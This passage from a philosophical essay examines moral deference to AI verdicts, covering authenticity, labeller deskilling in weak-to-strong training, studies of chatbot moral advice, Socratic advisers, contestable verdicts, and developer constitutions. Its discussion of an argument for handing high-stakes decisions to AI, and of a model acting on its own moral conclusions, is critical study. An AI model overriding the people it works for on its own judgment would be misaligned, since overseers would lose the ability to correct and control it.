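The woman could use the model in a similar way. She would act on her own loyalties and affections, and the model would alert her only when its judgment differed from hers. If she is right 80% of the time and the model 95%, as before, their judgments will differ on about 23 choices in 100, and she would make the other 77 as she does now.

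This would greatly reduce how often she acted on a verdict that wasn't her own, but the promise is one of the 23. Railton's solution helps her least when the model overrules her, because she has only the word "wrong", whereas Juan can see for himself why his way of life fails a standard he accepts.

The sister has no view of her own to check, so she would be adopting the verdict as her decision. If she paid, it would be out of a general wish to do right, and her nephew might feel about that as Anne feels about John. But the verdict settles only whether she pays, and she can still visit him in hospital because she is worried about him.

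### Being true to oneself

Some philosophers think this kind of alienation explains why people object to moral deference. *Moral testimony pessimism and the uncertain value of authenticity* (Mogensen, 2015) attributes the objection to an attachment to authenticity, which it describes as harmony between a person's inner and outer sides. On this account, people's values largely define who they are, so someone who acts on an adviser's moral verdict expresses the adviser's values, not her own. Following directions to a stadium doesn't raise the same problem, because few people define themselves by their beliefs about streets.

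Brick (2024), in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, tested this explanation on about 900 Americans. Some read that Eleanor took a friend's word that eating meat is wrong, and others read that she reached the same conclusion by thinking it through herself. Two other groups read similar stories about how to cook meat. Everyone rated, from 1 to 7, how true Eleanor was being to herself and how positively they felt about her.

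| | Thought it through | Took her friend's word |
|---|---|---|
| True to herself, moral question | 5.09 | 3.59 |
| True to herself, cooking question | 5.60 | 4.85 |
| Feelings about her, moral question | 4.81 | 4.11 |
| Feelings about her, cooking question | 4.94 | 4.94 |

Participants thought less of Eleanor when she deferred on a moral question, but not when she deferred about cooking. A statistical analysis suggested that this was partly because she seemed untrue to herself. However, only the moral story said that she asked her friend "rather than thinking further", so some participants may have been criticising her for not thinking. Participants who agreed that eating meat is wrong tended to rate her as truer to herself, so the ratings partly reflected whether they shared her conclusion.

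By this standard, the woman in the promise case is clearly inauthentic, because her payment expresses the opposite of what she feels. Her sister's case is less clear, because she has no inner view for the payment to misrepresent, but she also hasn't worked out the answer herself. Covaci (2019), in a doctoral thesis on moral deference, objects that people can defer authentically. The sister's deference might express how much she cares about doing right by her nephew, and she can be honest about where the verdict came from. The woman could make the same reply, but she would have to add that doing right matters more to her than the loyalty she gave up.

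Other people also have an interest in whether someone's acts are her own. Skarsaune argues in *Moral Deference and Authentic Interaction* (2016) that acting on our own moral judgment lets others get to know us, and that deference prevents this. Because the aunt deferred, her nephew can't tell from the payment whether she thinks he matters. Skarsaune holds that authenticity can outweigh a somewhat greater risk of wrongdoing in close relationships when little is at stake, but that deference is better between strangers when the stakes are high. The promise involves family and high stakes, and he finds that intuitions about such mixed cases differ.

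Authenticity also looks less valuable when the person's own view is bad. Covaci imagines Robert, who grew up in a sexist family and is trying to change. He can't see for himself what is wrong with saying that women who dress a certain way invite harassment, but he takes a friend's word that it is wrong and tells a colleague the same. It is hard to see what good being true to himself would have done. The same goes for an employer who sincerely thinks that promises to migrant farm workers don't count.

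Mogensen doubts that the ideal of authenticity survives philosophical scrutiny. If it doesn't, he thinks his explanation supports the optimists, because it traces the unease about deference to a value that people would do better to give up. The case of Robert supports the more limited conclusion that being true to oneself is worth less when one is prejudiced. The woman's loyalty to her brother isn't a prejudice, so this conclusion gives her no reason to abandon it.

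### Whose judgment the verdict is

Eleanor had no part in forming her friend's opinion, but the labellers helped form the model's verdict. If the verdict is their own judgment with the mistakes removed, they might accept it without alienation, but if it is someone else's judgment, they are in the same position as Eleanor.

Even a verdict derived entirely from the labellers' labels may not be their own. Suppose five labellers agree that breaking a promise to a dying man is permissible only if five conditions hold: the need is urgent, nobody else can pay, the man had a poor reason for his request, he had been told that the promise might not bind, and the person who breaks it gains nothing. Each labeller thinks that four of the conditions hold in this case, but each doubts a different one, so all five mark breaking the promise as "wrong".

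Now suppose the student has learned from other cases in which only one of these conditions was in doubt, and in each of them four of the five labellers answered "not wrong". The student learns the majority's view of every condition, combines them and outputs "not wrong" about the promise. None of the labellers accepts this result, although the student used only their answers to reach it. Theorists of group decisions call this kind of conflict a discursive dilemma.

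The labellers might come to accept the verdict. If each learned that the other four rejected her one doubt, she might reconsider it and conclude "not wrong" by herself. The verdict would then be her own, just as a person's second thoughts are.

People often follow their own more reflective selves without feeling alienated. A man who leaves his car keys at home before a party is letting his sober judgment overrule the judgment he will have after drinking. If a stranger took his keys, he would get home just as safely, but he would have more reason to complain, because the stranger's action doesn't depend on what he values the way his own plan does.

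The company could look for this dependence by retraining the model on labels from people who put loyalty above mercy. If it still output "not wrong" about the promise, the verdict would probably depend more on the pretraining text than on anyone's labels. One method that Anthropic's AI agents found would probably fail this test, because at its main step the labels determined only which end of an internal scale meant "better". Passing wouldn't be enough, because labellers' prejudices also affect the verdict, and their more reflective selves would presumably drop those. The labeller also needs a route from her present view to the model's, through steps that she would recognise as improvements when she took them. Correcting a mistaken belief about the family would be such a step, but ranking mercy over loyalty only because the model does would not. A model that passes both tests resembles her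 more reflective self, and one that fails either resembles a well-informed stranger.

Even a model that perfectly shared a person's values might have too much power over her. Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, discusses Thomas Hill's example of a wife who gladly defers to her husband's wishes in everything. Nobody coerces her, and her deference may come from her deepest self. Garnett argues that she still lacks a kind of autonomy, because she treats his wishes as weighty reasons whatever they are, which amounts to being ruled by him. Even if she chose this life autonomously, she is only partly its author.

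Garnett distinguishes such deference from trusting an expert, and the woman who consults the model about one promise is closer to the latter. She treats its output as evidence about what is right, not as a wish to satisfy. The difference would shrink if, for years, she did whatever the model recommended without ever asking whether it was still reliable. Because the company can retrain the model whenever it likes, the company's wishes would then guide her conduct much as the husband's wishes guide his wife's.

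### When a whole society defers

Shannon Vallor's *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) examines how technology can affect the characters of many people at once. Sociologists had used "deskilling" to describe what happened to craft workers when machines took over the difficult parts of their jobs. Vallor argues that people can lose moral skills in the same way, because they acquire and keep them through practice. Her examples include weapons that leave soldiers with less to judge, media habits that scatter attention, and robots that look after the sick or elderly in place of their families. She doesn't think the loss is inevitable, and thinks technology could also help people develop moral skills.

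Deskilling would cause a special problem for weak-to-strong training, which needs people to label the data for the next model. Suppose labellers who judge for themselves are right 80% of the time. After some years of relying on a model that is right 95% of the time, they copy its answers in 60% of cases. In the other 40%, they judge for themselves but are right only 70% of the time because they are out of practice.

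| | Before relying on the model | After |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are correct | 80% | 85% |
| Share of the model's mistakes that the labels correct | 80% | 28% |

The labels have become more accurate overall, because most now come from a good model. But they correct barely a quarter of that model's mistakes, so the next model would probably learn the rest. A company that checked only label accuracy would conclude that the labels had improved.

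In *The Artificial Spectator*, the Cosmos Institute warns that deskilling will go further, leaving people who can receive moral judgments but no longer generate them. The essay draws on Adam Smith, who thought that people learn to judge their own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it. Someone who asks an AI system instead gets an answer without practicing this kind of judgment. The essay gives the example of a judge who lets an algorithm choose sentences and so never learns to weigh justice against mercy. The argument is plausible, but it relies on a comparison with physical exercise and other habits. The essay doesn't measure how much deference it takes to weaken someone's judgment, and occasional advice may do no harm.

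In some settings, nobody would be left to feel alienated. Suppose a hospital charity used the model to decide which of 50,000 families deserved help, and paid out automatically. If the nephew were refused, no official would have acted against her convictions, because none would have considered his case. He would have nobody to ask for a reason, and nobody would have concluded that he should go without the operation. The charity's directors would be responsible for using the system, but they would have no opinion about him. This could be worse for him than a refusal from an official who disliked the rule she was applying, since she might at least have tried to get it changed.

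### The case for handing decisions over

Some people would accept all these losses for the sake of better decisions. The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog makes the case in a guest essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, provided that the systems revise their values in response to good arguments. The argument runs roughly as follows:

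1. Advanced AI systems could be more virtuous than people, as well as more intelligent and faster.
2. Almost every past society made terrible moral mistakes, so ours is probably making some too.
3. People often ignore good moral advice, so merely consulting AI systems would leave many of these mistakes in place.
4. People should therefore hand over the decisions, once they have strong evidence that the systems are trustworthy and good at philosophy.

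The third step targets people who would keep a human in charge. Bentham's Bulldog compares keeping a human in charge to giving a beginner a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion. The comparison assumes that people can identify the better moral judge as easily as the better chess player. If they could, Enoch's argument from the risk to others would also support handing over control. Bentham's Bulldog expects most of those others to be animals and digital minds, which have little say in human decisions.

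The essay also considers the objection that the resulting values might seem alien to us. It argues that human values will change beyond recognition over long periods anyway, unless someone locks in the present ones, as if the ancient Egyptians had imposed theirs on everyone since. People already leave the future to later generations who will disagree with them, and few want to prevent this.

This is a good reply to anyone who objects only that future values would be unfamiliar, but a weaker one to the worry about alienation. Our descendants may hold values that we would find bizarre, but they won't be alienated from those values if they hold them for their own reasons. They would be alienated if AI systems ran their society on values they didn't share. Bentham's Bulldog could answer that much of the change in human values isn't reflective either, because the values that last tend to be the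 ones that spread most easily. The woman's loyalty to her brother, for example, may owe more to her upbringing than to any reasoning, but it is still what she cares about, and she can question it.

A further reply appeals to what people would want if they knew more. Someone about to drink poison unknowingly has a reason to stop, because she would want to stop if she knew. The essay suggests that we likewise have reason to pursue whatever we would value after ideal reflection. But the drinker already wants to stay alive and only lacks a fact. The woman may know every fact about her nephew and still put her brother first, so reflection would have to change what she cares about. Even if what she would value after reflection gives her a reason to pay, she might not be paying for that reason. She could do what her ideal self would want and still be as alienated as George would be in the laboratory.

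Bentham's Bulldog recognises that someone might care about particular things, such as protecting the environment, without caring about the good whatever it turns out to be, but replies that few people who believe in moral facts are like this. Yet in arguing against keeping humans in charge, the same essay claims that people care about particular considerations that resonate with them and not much about doing whatever is best. If the second claim is true, a great many people would be alienated from decisions made for the sake of the good in general.

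The essay recommends that AI systems prove themselves on less important tasks, such as running a company, before people hand over decisions to them. It also suggests asking professional philosophers whether the systems are better at philosophy than the best humans. If the handover comes early, it would ideally include a legal process for taking back control. These safeguards would require people who can still tell good moral reasoning from bad. If Vallor is right that moral skill depends on practice, a society that had deferred for decades might have too few such people left to know when to take back control.

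## How people take moral advice from AI, and how to use it without deferring

The philosophers' examples describe what might happen when someone takes a moral verdict on trust, and psychologists and economists have begun to measure how people respond to moral advice from chatbots.

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 people from an online panel whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Before answering, each participant read advice for or against pushing him. Some of the advice included an argument, and the rest gave only a recommendation. ChatGPT wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from a moral adviser. The table shows how many participants then thought it right to push the stranger.

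| Supposed source | Advice to push him | Advice not to push him |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points. Adding an argument made the advice more plausible to participants, by about 0.65 points on a scale from 0 to 6, but did not make them significantly more likely to follow it. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people welcome any way out of a painful dilemma and afterwards find reasons for taking it.

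The experiment, which ran in May 2023, gave every group advice, so it can't show how far each recommendation moved people from their own views. People may also not have needed the arguments, because anyone who reads that pushing one man will save five already knows the main reason for pushing him.

### Selling the laptop to somebody else

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used more ordinary dilemmas, including one about a broken promise. Someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would sell for $300 online. Participants in Britain said what the seller should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one. GPT-4o wrote the advice they read.

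| Participants | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 189 | direction of the advice; whether it supposedly came from GPT-4o or a philosopher | selfish and altruistic advice produced answers about 13 points apart; the supposed source made no significant difference |
| 490 | direction of the advice; whether the chatbot had earlier been helpful or absurd | the two kinds of advice moved answers about 24 points apart; the chatbot's earlier performance made no significant difference |
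| 663 | whether selfish advice came with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones | good reasons moved people no further than none; absurd ones moved them the other way |

In the second study, the bad version of the chatbot suggested interpretive dance and potted plants to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. Participants rated it much lower than the good version and said they were less willing to follow it. But when both versions then gave the same advice about a dilemma, participants changed their answers about as much with either one. The chatbot's record had no detectable effect on these changes, even though an adviser's record is the best reason a labeller could have for trusting it.

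In the third study, a recommendation without reasons made answers about 7 points more selfish. A recommendation with absurd reasons, such as a claim that laptops become sentient and resent a low price, made them about 7 points more altruistic. The difference between these two groups was moderately large (a partial eta squared of 0.09, or about 9% of the variation left after other effects). Landes and colleagues had not predicted this reversal and urge caution about it. They conclude that people decide case by case, accepting a recommendation if it seems good enough and rejecting it if something is obviously wrong with it.

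The evidence that good reasons add nothing is weaker than it sounds. Estimates derived from the published averages put the shift in answers at about 10 points for advice with good reasons and 7 for advice without any, and a study of this size could easily miss a real difference of 3 points. The advice without reasons also restated the dilemma, including the higher price, so some participants may have reconsidered the question for themselves. That wouldn't count as deference on Howell's definition. The reasons for selling to the highest bidder are also obvious. A model's reasons might persuade the labellers much more if they pointed out something about the promise to the dying brother that the labellers had missed.

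### Whether explanations produce understanding

People have liked models' moral explanations for some time. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4, now an old model, had written one passage in each pair, and the other was chosen from the best answers by 68 undergraduates. Participants didn't know a computer was involved, and they rated GPT-4's passages as better overall (a large effect, r = 0.64), more intelligent and more trustworthy. Many of the acts were easy to judge, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, so the result concerns the quality of GPT-4's explanations and is little evidence about its judgment in hard cases.

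Good explanations may not turn deference into understanding. If the model added that the nephew's need was urgent and the old grudge was not, a labeller could accept "not wrong" for that reason instead of on the model's word, but the advice experiments suggest that she might have accepted it without the explanation. Her own account of what convinced her may not show whether the explanation made a difference. Participants in the third laptop study said that good reasons had made them rethink their answers more than a bare recommendation did, although their answers moved about equally far.

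None of these experiments tested understanding, which on Hills's account includes being able to judge new cases. A company could test it by giving some labellers the bare verdict and others the verdict with its reason, then asking both groups about a version of the promise in which the nephew wants the money for a car. Those who had grasped the reason should see that it no longer applies, while those who had only accepted the verdict might repeat "not wrong". The company wouldn't need to know whether the reason was morally correct, because the test only measures whether people can use it. Explanations could help people judge the new case even if they had no effect on people's answers to the original one.

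### Treating a verdict as a reason to doubt

On the view that Lee and colleagues explore, the labeller could also take the model's verdict of "not wrong" as a sign that she may have made a mistake, as their diner did with her share of the bill. She could then become less sure of her own answer without adopting the model's.

This avoids most objections to deference, but one of Crisp's is harder to avoid. He thinks that people who accept moral testimony hand over control of their moral sensibility. Lee and colleagues reply that a person who accepts it first revises her opinion of her own reliability. Someone who learned that she had judged a case under the influence of a mind-altering drug would be right to lose confidence in her judgment, and she would be exercising her autonomy in doing so.

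She then has to think again. She might reread the description, ask whether she would condemn a stranger for breaking the same promise, or talk it over with another labeller. Suppose, as before, that she is right 80% of the time, the model is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 cases they disagree on 230, and she is wrong in 190 of these. If rethinking leads her to correct 60% of those mistakes and abandon 10% of the 40 answers she had right, she is right in 910 cases, up from 800. Copying the model would have made her right in 950, so she gets most of the benefit while judging every case herself.

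This approach works less well when she knows that the model is reliable. If there is a 30% chance that its training failed, it is right in about 52% of their disagreements, and suspending judgment is sensible. If she is sure that training worked, it is right in 83% of them. Before she rethinks the case, she should then be only about 17% confident that breaking the promise is wrong, and so about 83% confident that it isn't. Lee and colleagues want to allow her to lose confidence in her old belief without adopting the new one, but losing this much confidence is nearly the same as adopting it. They mostly avoid this problem by assuming that the adviser is no more reliable than the listener.

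Lee and colleagues also tentatively suggest a limit that applies only to moral testimony. Bertie judges moral questions reliably but ignores his own conclusions. He says eating meat is wrong, then eats nothing but steak and invests in factory farms. Sally reaches the same judgment and gives up meat. They think Sally's view should count for more, because the aim of moral inquiry may be for people to act well together as well as to believe the truth. A model that only labels descriptions isn't a hypocrite like Bertie, because it never faces the choices it judges, but it doesn't live by its verdicts as Sally does either. A labeller who accepted this argument might therefore give its verdict less weight. The nephew could fairly reply that he needs someone who is right about his operation, whether or not they act on their own moral judgments.

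### Advisers that ask questions

A model could help with the rethinking by asking questions instead of giving a verdict. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai 2024) contrasts authority machines, which tell people what to do, with inspiration machines, which help them see something for themselves. If a man tells his friend that it is raining, her belief depends on his reliability, but if he points to the window, she can look for herself.

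In 2020, Lara and Deckers proposed a Socratic adviser that would supply relevant facts, ask what the user means by vague terms, point out contradictions and likely biases, and suggest ways to carry out a decision, but leave the decision to the user. A related proposal, iSAGE, is a language model adapted to one person's past moral views and choices. It could show her where they have changed or where her choices don't match her values.

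In the promise case, the model could withhold its verdict and search the labeller's earlier answers. Suppose she once excused a man who had promised his dying father never to sell the family farm, then sold it to pay for his daughter's medical treatment. The model could ask her how that promise differs from the one to the dying brother. She might answer that the farmer's father would have wanted his granddaughter treated, whereas the brother clearly wanted his son to have nothing. Or she might find no difference that matters and change her mind. Either way, she would be judging by her own standards and would have much less need to trust the model.

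A question can also suggest a verdict. *Rage against the authority machines* gives the example of asking a diner whether she is sure she wants steak instead of vegan pizza. A model that kept asking about the nephew's pain and never about his father's trust could lead a labeller to "not wrong" without ever stating that verdict. She would think she had reached the answer alone, so she would see no need to ask how reliable the model was. She could guard against this by having the model produce the best questions for each side.

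Users of this kind of adviser must also take its questions seriously without treating it as an authority, and they may not enjoy hearing that their views conflict. The laptop experiments suggest that many people would rather look at advice only briefly. Questioning is also slow. Spending ten minutes on each of the company's 40,000 descriptions would take nearly 6,700 hours, or about 1,500 hours if questioning were limited to the 23% of cases where the model's judgment differs from the labeller's.

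Some philosophers have proposed a less demanding design, in which users enter their values once and the system bases its advice on them. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, object that people don't have one fixed set of values to enter. Their values change with experience and with how someone describes a situation, and this flexibility helps them deal with new circumstances. Users could also accept advice only when it suited them, or ignore it and look for a second opinion. A questioning adviser doesn't need a fixed set of values, because it works with what the person thinks now. But users could still avoid its challenges, as the woman in the promise case could by closing the program when its questions became uncomfortable.

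### Verdicts that people can contest

Questions help people who are still deciding. Once a model has given a verdict, people also need a way to object, especially if an institution acts on it. Aijaz (2024), in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, proposes five grounds for objecting. The right-hand column applies them to the promise.

| Ground | What the objector would show | Possible objection |
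|---|---|---|
| Ethical | the verdict violates a defensible moral theory or an accepted standard | it permits betraying a dying man's trust |
| Epistemological | the facts or the training data are wrong, incomplete or biased | the description left out that the son had robbed his father |
| Explainable | nobody can tell what led to the verdict | the only output is "not wrong" |
| Empirical | the system fails in practice or when the case changes | it gives the same output when the nephew wants a car |
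| Evaluative | people can't give feedback, intervene or overrule it | a charity pays or refuses automatically, with no appeal |

An objector doesn't have to be a better judge than the model. The brother's widow might be wrong about most promises and still know one fact about the family quarrel that changes the case. A right to object would also help the nephew if a charity's automated system turned him down, because someone would have to consider his case and answer him. People who accept an uncontested verdict are still deferring, but at least others have had a chance to correct it.

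Aijaz acknowledges that objections usually come only after a system is in use, when it may already have made millions of decisions. In medicine or war there may be no time to object, and the legal route is often unclear. The paper illustrates the scheme with examples but doesn't test whether it would lead to better decisions.

The scheme also depends on who rules on the objections. Aijaz gives human decisions precedence over the system's. If the labellers could overrule the model whenever they disagreed with it, the final answers would be their own, and only 80% would be right. Requiring them to identify a specific error would preserve more of the model's advantage, but the ethical ground for objecting is so broad that it hardly restricts them. A Kantian could use it to object to a verdict of "not wrong", and a utilitarian could use it to object to a verdict of "wrong". A review panel would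 have to choose between them, and if its members shared the labellers' prejudice against migrant farm workers, it would side with the employers.

### When the reasons are too hard to follow

These alternatives all work best when people can follow the reasons once they look for them. In the earlier example, the labeller could correct 60% of her mistakes by rethinking them. The table shows what happens if the reasons are harder to follow and she can correct fewer, with everything else unchanged.

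| Mistakes she can correct | Cases she gets right, out of 1,000 | Disagreements that remain | Share of these in which the model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 910 | 112 | 68% |
| 20% | 834 | 188 | 81% |
| None | 796 | 226 | 84% |

When she can follow most of the reasons, rethinking helps her a lot. It also gives her more reason to keep the views that survive, because the model is right in 68% of the remaining disagreements, down from 83% before she rethought. When she can't follow any of the reasons, she does slightly worse by rethinking, because she sometimes abandons a correct answer. The model is then right in about the same share of the remaining disagreements as at the start, and she has to keep her less reliable answer, take the model's word or remain undecided.

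Questions fail for a similar reason. A teacher can lead a pupil through a proof by asking about one small step at a time. But if the case for breaking the promise rested on a comparison of thousands of other promises, no short series of questions would let a labeller see it. The model could ask simpler questions that led her to the same answer, but she would then believe it for reasons other than the real ones. *Rage against the authority machines* accepts that people can learn from inspiration only what their patience, knowledge and abilities allow, whereas deference can take them further.

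People could still contest some verdicts they couldn't follow. The widow could point out a false statement about the family, or a labeller could find that rewording the description changed the output. But neither could show that the model had given loyalty too little weight. Dividing a long argument among several people would help if each could check one part, but each would still have to defer to the others about the rest, although the others could at least answer questions.

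### What developers tell their models to do

Developers have to decide how a model should behave if its moral conclusions differ from theirs. Anthropic addressed this in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company doesn't want Claude's ethics to be limited by Anthropic's own mistakes or by those of Claude's time and place. If Claude comes to see further than people do, Anthropic hopes Claude will use legitimate argument to help them see further too.

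The constitution is much more restrictive about action. Claude may reach unconventional conclusions when it discusses ethics, but it should keep a very strong default of behaving conventionally and respecting norms that most people share. If its reasoning seriously conflicts with those norms, it should take this as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing it seems. This resembles the advice of Lee and colleagues, except that here the model should doubt itself because people disagree. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a comparable document, also restricts action by telling models not to adopt goals of their own, such as enforcing morality.

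The promise example shows how such a policy could work. The shared norms in Anthropic's constitution include both keeping commitments and caring for others, so they don't settle whether the woman should pay for the operation. Claude could argue that she should, but it shouldn't move her brother's money on its own initiative. She could then reject the argument if it were mistaken, though she might also reject a correct one, and her nephew would go without his operation. The same policy would have let a model argue against slavery in a society that accepted it, but would have discouraged the model from acting on that conclusion.

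A policy of this kind relies on people to weigh the model's arguments. In the advice experiments, recommendations influenced people about as much without reasons as with them, so a developer couldn't tell from people's agreement alone whether the argument had persuaded them or they had deferred to the model. The developer could find out more by asking them to apply the argument to a case the model hadn't discussed.
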